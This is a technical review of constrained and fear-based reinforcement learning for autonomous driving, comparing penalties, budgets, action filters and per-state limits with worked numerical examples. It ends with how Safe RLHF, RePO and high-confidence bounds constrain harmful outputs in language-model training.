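SAGE's critic target subtracts λF from the estimated value of the next action. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the lowest critic estimate for the next action is 8. With λ = 4 and a next-step fear F of 0.25, the target is 1 + 0.9 × (8 − 1) = 7.3. Without the fear penalty, it would be 8.2.

Hu and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy and λ, repeating the exact update converges to a single set of values. Each repetition multiplies the largest difference between two sets of estimates by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the difference falls to at most 35% of its initial size after ten repetitions. This result does not cover errors in the neural networks or changes in λ during training.

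The actor learns to choose actions with a high Q − λF, training on states from both real driving and rollouts. If accelerating has Q = 9 and F = 0.25, and braking has Q = 8.5 and F = 0.05, then λ = 4 gives scores of 8.0 and 8.3, which favors braking. Lowering λ to 2 gives 8.5 and 8.4, which favors accelerating, and the preference switches at λ = 2.5.

The multiplier's loss has the same form as in SAC-Lagrangian, with fear in place of cost:

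multiplier loss = E[λ(F₀ − F)]

The multiplier λ increases by 0.1 when F₀ = 0.10, the average fear is 0.15 and the step size is 2. The average includes only states from real driving, so imagined emergencies do not directly raise λ.

SAGE collided in 8.8% of the 100 ordinary Waymo test scenes, compared with 12.4% for FNI-RL. The fear constraint may not explain the difference, because SAGE also learned from an expert that took over in dangerous moments during training. Its reward encouraged safe driving too, subtracting 1 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road.

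### What a limit on fear guarantees

Suppose the world model's violation probabilities are correct on average, and every violation is a collision. Rearranging the fear constraint then gives a limit on the real collision rate:

collision probability per step ≤ (F₀ − (1 − β) × average uncertainty) / β

With F₀ = 0.25, β = 0.7 and an average uncertainty of 0.6, the right side is 0.10. If the uncertainty falls to 0.2 as the model trains on more data, the right side rises to 0.27. The agent could therefore become almost three times as likely to crash and still satisfy the same limit on fear. Separate limits on predicted cost and uncertainty would prevent this.

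The limit also applies to the average step rather than the whole trip, which is what matters to passengers. With F₀ = 0.01 and no uncertainty, the formula allows a collision probability of 0.014 per step. A car with that probability at every step would complete a 600-step trip without a collision about once in 5,600 attempts. To keep the risk near 1% per trip, F₀ would have to be about 0.000012. An average uncertainty of 0.01 contributes 0.003 to fear, roughly 250 times that limit. A single limit on the combined score therefore cannot realistically be used to limit accident risk.

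These calculations assume correct predictions, but world models can underestimate danger. *AD-R1* (2025) describes "optimistic" models that predict a safe outcome for an unsafe plan, for example by omitting another road user from the prediction. The project trained a model to predict failures more reliably, and using it as a critic substantially reduced safety violations in difficult simulations. This supports learning from imagined danger, but only with a model that has learned to predict failures.

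Training can make optimistic errors worse, because the actor favors actions whose danger the model underestimates. The actor does the same with a cost critic. To check the model for these errors, a designer can group steps by predicted collision probability and count the collisions that follow in each group. This takes a lot of driving when collisions are rare. If 1% of trips end in a collision, observing ten collisions takes about 1,000 trips.

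Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the fear signal may be inaccurate when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual. They present SAGE as a practical way to reduce risk rather than a guarantee of safety.

### Brain-SAD's criticism of FNI-RL

Rong and colleagues argue that fear in FNI-RL is a fixed function of the current state. Two scenes with similar states therefore get similar fear scores, even if another driver is about to turn in only one of them. The score also doesn't reflect what the car's own action will lead to.

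The objection is strongest if the agent subtracts fear from the Q-value at the present step, because every action then loses the same amount, as with the intrinsic fear classifier. But Rong and colleagues also write that FNI-RL limits cumulative fear. If accelerating leads to states with more fear than braking does, the cumulative totals for the two actions differ, even though each state's score doesn't depend on the action. The agent then relies on the critic having learned these totals well.

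The description of FNI-RL as static is also hard to reconcile with TMIS-Turbo's account, which emphasizes forecasting hazards with a world model. Rong and colleagues are right that a fear signal should reflect an action's consequences, but they may overstate how much FNI-RL ignores those consequences.

Brain-SAD calculates fear separately for each candidate action. Its ensemble simulates several steps from the current state and that action. Brain-SAD then combines the predicted collision risk and spread using the same β-weighted formula as SAGE.

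### Two policies for two levels of danger

Brain-SAD has one policy for normal traffic and another for emergencies. It chooses between them using two running scores named after brain chemicals, norepinephrine for nervousness and serotonin for calmness. High fear raises the nervousness score, and low fear raises the calmness score. Brain-SAD switches to the emergency policy when nervousness outweighs calmness.

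The running scores add a delay. Suppose the nervousness and calmness scores both start at 0.5, and each new score is the average of its old value and a new signal, which is fear for nervousness and 1 − fear for calmness. Brain-SAD learns the actual weights during training, but equal weights show the effect. A fear of 0.8 moves the scores to 0.65 and 0.35, so the emergency policy takes over. If fear then drops to 0.4, the scores become 0.525 and 0.475, and the emergency policy stays in control for one more step. The delay can prevent rapid switching, but it could also postpone the response to a sudden hazard after a long calm stretch.

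The policy for normal traffic proposes several actions and reweights them:

new weight ∝ old probability × exp((Q_reward − λΨ)/η)

Here Ψ combines the cost critic's estimate with the action's fear. The policy is trained to keep the average Ψ within a limit, and η controls how sharply the weights respond to differences in score. Suppose two actions are equally likely at first, with rewards of 10 and 9 and fear costs of 0.5 and 0.1. With λ = 5 and η = 1, their scores are 7.5 and 8.5, so the action with the lower fear cost gets 73% of the weight. Training moves the policy toward these weights, while another limit prevents a large change in a single update.

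The emergency policy proposes a steering angle and an acceleration, and a safeguard corrects them before the car acts. For each nearby vehicle on a collision course, Brain-SAD calculates the required deceleration:

required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − minimum distance))

If the minimum distance is 4 meters, a vehicle 20 meters away and closing at 8 m/s requires the car to brake at 2 m/s². If another vehicle requires 3 m/s², the car must brake at least that hard. The safeguard picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Rong and colleagues call this braking limit a "fear boundary", but it is calculated from speeds and distances rather than from the learned fear signal.

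### What Brain-SAD's tests support

Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD in SUMO. In Scene A the car turned left through two streams of traffic. In Scene B it crossed straight through three streams, and another car turned in suddenly at the 39th second. They calculated success rates over three rounds of 150 training episodes, with any episode that ended without a collision as a success. Converted from those rates, the numbers of collisions in 450 episodes are:

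| Version | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6 | 11 |
| Full system without rollouts | 21 | 18 |
| Normal-traffic policy only | 10 | 12 |
| Normal-traffic policy without fear cost | 15 | 29 |
| Emergency policy only | 21 | 30 |
| Emergency policy without its safety limits | 60 | 81 |

The full system had four fewer collisions than the normal-traffic policy alone in Scene A and one fewer in Scene B. These differences are too small to show that two policies are safer than one. However, the full system finished Scene B faster, averaging 22.3 seconds compared with 29.8 for the normal-traffic policy.

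The fear cost made a larger difference. Removing it from the normal-traffic policy raised collisions in Scene B from 12 to 29. When Rong and colleagues also removed the limit on how far the policy could change in one update, collisions fell to 23. The drop is surprising if the limit helps, and it suggests that a difference of six collisions could be chance.

Removing Ψ removes both the cost critic's estimate and the fear signal, so the test does not show that fear based on actions works better than fear based on states. A direct test of the criticism of FNI-RL would compare Brain-SAD with a version that differs only in using a fear score that ignores the action. The researchers report that the full system outperformed existing methods, with more successful trips, shorter travel times and faster recovery from near-collisions.

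### Adding curiosity

Fear that includes uncertainty can keep an agent away from places where it needs to learn. Suppose β is 0.7. An unfamiliar road with no predicted collision risk and an uncertainty of 0.6 has a fear of 0.18, while a familiar road with a collision probability of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.05 has a fear of 0.155. The fear penalty is therefore lower on the road with the known danger. If the agent always avoids the unfamiliar road, it never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty.

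Curiosity rewards can work against a fear signal. Khanzada and Kwon use disagreement between world models as a reward, so their driving agent seeks out situations that its models predict poorly. A fear signal that includes the same disagreement would discourage the agent from entering them. Whether to reward or penalise disagreement should depend on the situation, because an agent can learn more safely on an unfamiliar empty street than at an unfamiliar motorway junction.

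*“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines fear and curiosity for ground vehicles. *Including “fear” and “curiosity” in RL applied to robot navigation* describes a policy constraint that evaluates potential hazards while encouraging the vehicle to explore unknown areas. A new replay mechanism adjusts how often the agent trains on each record according to how threatening and unfamiliar the record is. In simulation and on real vehicles, the method learned from less data and achieved higher success rates. Lipton and colleagues found no gain from replaying failures more often, so it would be useful to measure the contributions of the replay mechanism and the constraint separately.

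SAGE uses curiosity to increase caution. It measures curiosity as the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. A large distance lowers the level of fear at which the expert takes over, rather than earning the agent a reward. The agent can therefore learn about an unfamiliar situation from the expert's driving, but only while an expert is available.

### How far the amygdala explains the design

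The comparison with the brain helps explain some broad design choices in these systems. TMIS-Turbo cites research that the amygdala predicts danger and that animals need to forecast hazards to survive. A designer could reasonably conclude from this that an agent should predict danger before it suffers harm, and should treat that prediction separately from ordinary reward. Brain-SAD also separates normal driving from emergency braking, based on its account of separate action pathways in the brain.

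The comparison with brain anatomy does not imply a weighted sum of collision probability and spread, a multiplier, or an ensemble of networks. The norepinephrine and serotonin scores in Brain-SAD are running totals with learned weights, and renaming them would not change how they work.

Recent research also questions whether the amygdala is simply a fear center. Dartmouth's *The Brain's Primitive 'Fear Center' Is Actually a Sophisticated Mediator* reports that the amygdala helps the brain choose between learning about actions and learning about features of a situation, and comes to favor whichever is more reliable. This choice resembles the dispute over whether fear should depend on actions or states, and the finding suggests weighing both by their reliability. Brain-SAD instead switches policies according to the level of danger. Northeastern University's *What Does Fear Look Like in the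 Brain?* adds that different fears, such as fear of heights and fear of other people, involve different brain areas.

The timing doesn't match well either. *Brain scans map multiple "low road" fear pathways* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a study of 113 people that mapped several routes from the thalamus, a relay for the senses, to the amygdala. Animal studies describe such routes as shortcuts for sensory information. A rollout is slower, since the system has to run the ensemble again for each imagined step. *Scientists identify an overlooked brain region that sustains fear responses* (Dolan, 2026) describes a region that keeps fear responses going after the first warning fades, which is a closer parallel to Brain-SAD's delayed return to normal driving.

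He and colleagues conclude that their results shed light on the "crucial role of simulating the amygdala function". FNI-RL performs well in comparisons with other agents, but the same algorithm would perform just as well if it were described without reference to the brain. HealthDay's *passengers brain signals may help self driving cars make safer choices* describes a vehicle that takes its fear signal from actual brains, monitoring its passengers' brain activity and driving more cautiously when it detects stress.

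## Choosing between a penalty, a budget and a hard constraint

A fear signal measures danger but does not settle how the agent should respond to it. The designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, set a budget for the average, or impose a limit at every step. At the junction from the opening section, this choice changes how the car drives:

| Rule | What the car does | Average reward | Collisions per 1,000 crossings |
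|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 114 per collision | always goes | 10 | 40 |
| Fixed penalty of 115 per collision | always waits | 6 | 5 |
| Budget of 0.01 collisions on average | goes one time in seven | 6.57 | 10 |
| Limit of 0.01 on every crossing | always waits | 6 | 5 |

The rewards in the table exclude the penalty. Only the budget produces the 10 collisions per 1,000 crossings that the designer was willing to accept. The limit on every crossing prevents the car from ever going, because going carries a risk of 0.04 each time.

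A penalty of 115 and a limit on every crossing lead to the same driving here, but only the limit still works if the reward for going changes. If that reward rose from 10 to 11, the penalty needed to make the car wait would rise from about 114.3 to 5/0.035, or about 143. A car with a penalty of 115 would then always go, while the limit would still forbid it.

### When a penalty can replace a constraint

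In some problems, a fixed penalty leads to the same policy as a budget. Suppose the car can cross at any fraction x of its top speed, for a reward of 10x and a collision probability of 0.04x². A budget of 0.01 allows x up to 0.5. With a penalty of w per collision, the car maximizes 10x − 0.04wx², which peaks at x = 125/w, so w = 250 also gives x = 0.5. Small errors in the penalty have small effects. At w = 240, which is 4% too low, the car crosses at 0.52 of its top speed and exceeds the budget by 8.5%.

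*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the general condition for deep learning, where training minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a reward. If the loss and the constrained quantity are both convex (their graphs curve upward like a bowl), the constrained solution is also one of the best solutions under the right penalty. The speed example meets this condition because each increase in speed adds more risk than the one before.

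No penalty could single out the right mixture at the junction because the graph of reward against cost is a straight line between going and waiting.

If the curve bends the other way, no penalty coefficient works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best solution is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. Any penalty coefficient below 1 leads to x = π/2, where the loss is 0 but sin x is twice the limit. Any coefficient above 1 leads to x = 0, where sin x is 0 but the loss is 1. A coefficient of exactly 1 makes these two solutions equally good.

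An adjustable multiplier does not automatically solve this problem either, because the plain update rule fails to converge on it. With proportional-integral control and enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues reached the right solution at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

Randomizing can straighten such a curve. Tossing a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 gives an average sin x of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than the loss of 0.87. But half of the tosses give a sin x of twice the limit, so this is only acceptable when the limit applies to the average.

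Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many training runs. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network had to use no more than half of its parameters, and finding an acceptable coefficient took seven complete runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. With a multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes did, at an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that met the requirement by the smallest margin. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good coefficient. Neither example involves reinforcement learning, where multipliers oscillate more, but in the Safety-Gymnasium tests described earlier, the plain update rule also matched or beat the best fixed value.

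They also argue that a budget makes safety decisions more accountable. Raising a budget from 10 collisions to 20 is a visible decision that someone can question, while lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

### A penalty large enough to act as a hard limit

A fixed penalty can also act like a limit at every step if it is so large that no reward can make up for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), which introduced SMBPO, derives how large the penalty has to be.

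A crash can become unavoidable before it happens. A fast car a few meters from a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but braking will no longer help. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a violation follows within H steps, whatever the agent does. The best an unsafe path can do is earn the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then receive the terminal penalty P:

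best unsafe return = r_max (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − γᴴP

The worst a safe path can do is earn the lowest reward, r_min, forever, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). Every safe path therefore scores above every unsafe one if

P > [(r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max] / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent can earn a discounted reward of at most 9.56 in ten steps. A penalty ten steps away counts for 0.904 of its full value, so it has to exceed 9.56/0.904, or about 10.6, to outweigh that reward. If disaster becomes unavoidable 50 steps before it happens, the agent can earn up to 39.5 first and the penalty counts for only 0.605 of its full value, so it has to exceed 65.3. At 300 steps, the penalty has to exceed about 1,940.

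SMBPO recalculates the penalty during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth had to move forward without its head touching the ground. SMBPO earned similar or better returns than four safe reinforcement learning algorithms that use no world model, with far fewer violations. Two of those algorithms use a learned critic to filter out risky actions, so a penalty combined with a good model can be safer than a filter that relies on an inaccurate critic. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning.

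The proof requires a world model whose predicted next states always include the true one, and an agent that assumes the worst of those states will occur. In practice, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the predictions because assuming the worst case seemed to make the agent explore too little.

The derivation also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. At the junction, even waiting leads to a collision once in 200 crossings, so no path is completely safe. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension that calls an action unsafe if its probability of eventually causing a violation is at least p. It assumes that a violation follows an unsafe action within H steps with probability at least q, which they note cannot exceed p. Because of this limit, one of their inequalities has no solution when rewards lie between 0 and 1, however large the penalty. Two actions with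 risks just above and just below p are almost equally dangerous, so a difference in reward can outweigh the difference in risk.

SAGE's penalty for a violation comes from the same derivation with fear added, but it has the mismatch noted earlier between counting fear once per path and at every step. To allow for fear between 0 and 1, Hu and colleagues increase the penalty by λ/γᴴ. If fear is counted at every step, the increase should be λγ/((1 − γ)γᴴ), which is 99 times as large when γ = 0.99. With the same γ, H = 10 and λ = 1, their formula gives a penalty of 11.7, and the corrected one gives about 120.

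The smaller penalty fails only if a safe path has much higher fear than an unsafe one. This would rarely happen if fear were just an accurate collision prediction, but SAGE's fear also includes uncertainty, which can stay high on a safe but unfamiliar road. The penalty must also grow whenever λ does.

### Filters that block or correct actions

A large penalty gives no protection until the agent has learned to respond to it, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a violation may be unacceptable even during training. A filter between the policy and the motors can work from the first step if the designer can supply the information it needs.

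The simplest filter is a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. The designer needs a way to recognize unsafe actions and a safe action to use instead. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) uses a learned world model for the check and also trains the policy with a critic that estimates future cost, so the policy itself learns to balance reward and safety.

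Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest permitted one, as Brain-SAD's emergency policy does. Projection requires a mathematical description of the permitted actions in every state.

Engineers often derive that description from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive wherever the controller can still keep the system safe. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

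rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α controls how fast the system may use up its safety margin. Take the car from the previous section, which travels at 8 m/s toward a stopped truck, and suppose it can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 meters, so h can be the distance to the truck minus the stopping distance. With α = 1 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 3.5 m/s² when the truck is 20 meters away. If it is still traveling at 8 m/s at 10 meters, it has to brake at 2.75 m/s² or more, and at 6.4 meters it has to brake at the full 5 m/s².

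Distance alone would be a poor choice for h. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterward, so a filter that acted only when the distance ran out would be too late. The calculation also depends on the figure for maximum braking, which is wrong on a wet road.

A suitable h is much harder to find for systems with many variables, and the functions that engineers can verify often make a robot too cautious. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid calculating h in advance. They begin with a small region, such as the states close to a steady hover, where a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe. They then train a backup policy to return the robot to this region without a violation. In operation, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and permits only actions after which the backup policy can still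 return the robot safely.

The backup policy doesn't need to be proven to work everywhere, because the filter relies on the simulated escape. A better backup policy lets the robot move more freely. The main policy trains with the filter in place and gradients pass through the correction, so the main policy learns what its corrected actions achieve. In tests on lane keeping and on a drone flying loops, the method was 100% safe and outperformed all the alternatives.

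This guarantee requires exact equations of motion with no randomness, and the drone's state had only ten variables. The state in one of SAGE's driving tasks has 29 variables, many of which describe other vehicles, and there is no known equation for how their drivers behave.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep the idea of a barrier but don't use a model of the motion. Their safety index combines the distance to an obstacle with the closing speed, so it rises before a collision. The index must fall at every step while it is above zero, and stay below zero once it is there. They train a network on recorded steps to predict how each action changes the index, and use multipliers to train the policy to follow the rule. The final policies had no violations in Safety Gym or in driving tests that connected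 a real vehicle controller to a simulator. The designer still has to choose the formula for the index, and every state must have an action that satisfies the rule. The agent can also commit violations while it is learning.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) learns the barrier as well, so the designer doesn't have to write one by hand. A critic predicts whether the system will stay safe over the next H steps, and a filter corrects actions that the critic rates as too risky. How well the filter works depends on how accurate the critic is.

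### Blocking compared with penalizing

Saunders and colleagues compared agents that could not carry out catastrophic actions with agents that only received a penalty for them. A person first watched a new agent play an Atari game for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic action. In Pong the catastrophic action was the forbidden paddle move described earlier, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own barriers. A classifier then learned to imitate the person and took over for the rest of training. The researchers set its threshold low to try to catch every catastrophe. When the classifier blocked an action in Pong, it moved the paddle up instead, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot.

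The blocked agents had no catastrophes in either game. The penalized agents had fewer as training went on but did not eliminate them, because of the forgetting described earlier. The classifier did not forget, because its training ended before it took over. The blocked agents' scores also improved faster.

The blocked agents also received a penalty for each attempt, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding blocking to a penalty, not of blocking alone. The penalty was fixed, so the result provides little evidence about budgets. Saunders and colleagues claim complete prevention only for simple kinds of catastrophe, such as these two.

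The classifier saved a lot of human work. Labeling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level. At that rate, a person would have had to watch for 500 hours without it, although the paper gives 125.

### A separate limit for every state

A filter needs advance knowledge that a designer may not have, while a policy can meet an average budget and still be dangerous in one place. Suppose half of the car's crossings are at an open junction, where going has a collision probability of 0.002, and half are at the original junction, where the probability is 0.04. With an average budget of 0.01, the best policy always goes at the open junction, which leaves enough of the budget to go in 37% of crossings at the original one. It then has 18 collisions per 1,000 crossings at the original junction, nearly twice the budget.

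*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives every starting state its own limit on expected future cost. With these limits, the car in the example still goes at the dangerous junction one time in seven, and its average reward drops from 8.74 to 8.29. A neural network learns a multiplier λ(s) for each state, because a continuous problem has infinitely many states. The method doesn't need a model of the motion.

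The learned multipliers also show from which states no policy can meet the safety limit. λ(s) falls to zero in states well within the limit and settles at a positive value in states exactly at it. In states where no policy can meet the limit, λ(s) grows indefinitely, so in practice the designer chooses a threshold above which to treat it as infinite. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 meters to stop, so λ(s) should grow in any state where an obstacle is closer than that.

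Ma, Guan and colleagues report fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods. They also state a theorem that the best policy under a separate limit for each starting state earns at least as much as the best policy under an average limit. The example of the two junctions shows the opposite. If safety is possible from every starting state, a policy that meets every separate limit also meets the average limit, so the average limit allows at least as many policies. Any gain in reward in the experiments must therefore come from better training, not from the stricter constraint.

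Multiplier networks are hard to train. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons besides the usual oscillation. Raising the multiplier for a hazard also raises it for safe states nearby, and once the policy avoids the hazard, the network can lose the high multiplier it learned there. The proposed method uses an augmented Lagrangian and trains the network to match a target multiplier for each state.

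On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this version had the best overall balance of return and cost. At high speeds, the older network rated almost everywhere as dangerous, while the new one raised its multipliers mainly around the obstacles, where the robot needs more room to brake.

These methods are stricter than a budget on average cost but do not enforce a hard limit. The researchers raised the limit on discounted cost from zero to 0.1 to keep the agents from becoming too cautious. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 allows a violation that is certain to happen about 230 steps later.

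### When caution turns into inaction

Suppose the car at the junction can also stay parked, for a reward of 0 and no risk. Waiting for a gap is worth 6 − 0.005λ, which is negative when the penalty λ exceeds 1,200. If a designer sets the penalty at 1,500 as a precaution, the car never crosses. A hard limit of zero risk has the same effect.

A budget can correct this kind of mistake. A parked car has no collisions, so with a step size of 1,000 and a budget of 0.01, λ falls by 10 per round. A car that starts with λ at 1,500 begins to cross after about 30 rounds. A budget on fear may not correct the mistake as easily. If the fear signal includes uncertainty, a car parked somewhere unfamiliar can exceed the budget without moving, and λ then keeps rising.

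Lowering λ does not help if the reward critic has wrongly learned that no action is worthwhile. *The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) describes agents that become inactive after repeated punishment and compares them to animals with learned helplessness. The test environment was a 20-by-20 grid with a goal worth 10 points and a central zone where every move lost points. An ordinary DQN agent got stuck in the zone and almost never reached the goal. A curiosity bonus for surprising outcomes did not help, because the punishment soon became predictable and the bonus disappeared.

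Shahid's remedy is a network that uses the last 50 steps to estimate how bad the next 20 will be. If the estimate is high enough and the agent is inside the zone, the system overrides the agent with a random move, and it cannot do so again for at least ten steps. Agents with this system learned to reach the goal and escaped from two kinds of trap they had not encountered in training.

It is unclear why the remedy works so well. The random moves use the same four directions the agent already had, and the ordinary agent also moved at random at least 10% of the time during training. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary agent extra random moves inside the zone. The designer also has to mark the zone in advance, which requires knowing where the agent will get stuck. The paper gives the punishment as 0.1 points per move in the text but 2 in the diagram.

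### Which to choose

Ramirez and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a quantity is a preference or a requirement. A smooth ride is a preference, and a fixed penalty suits it well because a much faster trip may be worth a little more jolting.

A budget is the best default for a requirement that allows a small, known rate of violations. The designer can state the rate and check it, and λ can fall again if the agent becomes too cautious. If some places are much more dangerous than others, the designer can set a separate budget for each kind of place, such as blind junctions. Separate budgets are simpler and more stable than a multiplier network, which makes sense mainly when nobody can list the dangerous places in advance.

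The designer needs a filter if a single violation is unacceptable or if the agent has to be safe while it learns. A filter is worth building only where an action's consequences are predictable, which is true of stopping distances but not of other drivers' intentions. In a simulator, where violations harm nobody, a terminal penalty can replace the filter during training if outcomes are nearly deterministic and disaster becomes unavoidable only a few steps before it happens.

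A filter and a budget work well together. A policy trained within a budget should rarely need correction, so if corrections become more frequent, the designer can tell that something has changed. But the two should not depend on the same prediction. SAGE uses its fear signal both for the budget and for deciding when an expert takes over, so both can miss a hazard that the world model misses. Brain-SAD calculates its braking limit from measured speeds and distances, so the limit still works when the fear signal is wrong.

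## Constraining the training of language models

Developers of language models also have to choose between a penalty, a budget and a hard limit. A chatbot should answer questions well without, for example, explaining how to build a weapon. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, a harmful response can still score well by being very helpful, as under a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives harm a separate score and a budget.

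### Text generation as a constrained problem

The language model is the actor. It generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

| Part of the CMDP | Self-driving car | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| State | position and speed of nearby traffic | the prompt and the response so far |
| Action | braking or steering | the next token |
| Episode | one trip | one response |
| Reward | progress | the reward model's score for helpfulness |
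| Cost | collisions | the cost model's score for harm |
| Budget | collisions allowed per trip | an average cost of at most 0, later −3 |

The two models score only complete responses, so both scores come with the last token. Unlike the costs in earlier sections, this cost can be negative. Zero is the boundary between safe and harmful responses, and a clearly safe response has a cost well below zero.

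### How Safe RLHF trains a model

Annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to financial crime. The annotators then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators agreed in 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they had to combine both into one ranking.

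The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with the loss

cost model loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response in a pair, C₂ is the cost of the other, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so it ranks the responses but does not fix where zero lies. The other two terms use the labels to fix it. In these terms, an unsafe response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2.

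PPO-Lagrangian then trains the language model, using a reward critic and a cost critic. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. Dai and colleagues put half of this penalty in the reward and half in the cost, so that its strength is the same at every value of λ.

The multiplier follows a slightly different rule from the one described earlier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (average cost − budget)

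With λ = 1, α = 0.04, a budget of −3 and an average cost of −1, ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.083. Because the rule updates ln λ, λ can shrink toward zero but never reach it.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and ran the whole procedure three times. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added these to the training set. The budget was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

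Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The team also had people compare the models' responses in pairs and converted the results to Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

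These gains come from new prompts and labels as well as from the multiplier. A separate test compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favored helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but Safe RLHF still improved both more, according to GPT-4's comparisons.

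### What an average over prompts can hide

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for every possible response.

Suppose 96% of prompts are ordinary and the model's responses to them have a cost of −4. The other 4% ask about one poison, and the model always gives dangerous instructions, which have a cost of 20. The average cost is 0.96 × (−4) + 0.04 × 20 = −3.04. This meets the budget of −3, so the multiplier falls even though everyone who asks about the poison gets a harmful answer.

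The negative costs partly cause this failure, as in AutoCost's robot tests, because very safe answers to ordinary questions offset the dangerous ones. But a 5% budget on the share of harmful responses would not detect the failure either, because only 4% of all responses are harmful.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the offsetting "safety compensation" and found it in practice. They took a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost did not make it safer.

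### Limits on each response

RePO replaces the cost C with max(C, 0) and sets the budget to zero. A safe response can no longer offset a harmful one, so the model meets the budget only if every response is safe. RePO keeps both critics. Its multiplier rises after every batch that contains a harmful response, until it reaches a maximum, and never falls.

| Model | Safe responses, by cost model | Safe responses, by GPT-4 |
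|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B before safety training | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B with RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF on both models and by both judges. It also slightly raised the average helpfulness score, while Safe RLHF lowered it. Still, GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe, so training with a limit on every response did not guarantee that every response met it. GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts, which may explain part of the gap between the columns. Another likely reason is that the models were trained using the first column's cost model, so they had learned to score well on it.

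### High-confidence bounds and limits on the tail

An average measured on a limited number of prompts can also look safe by luck. HC-RLHF, from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tests the trained model on prompts held back from training and calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √n

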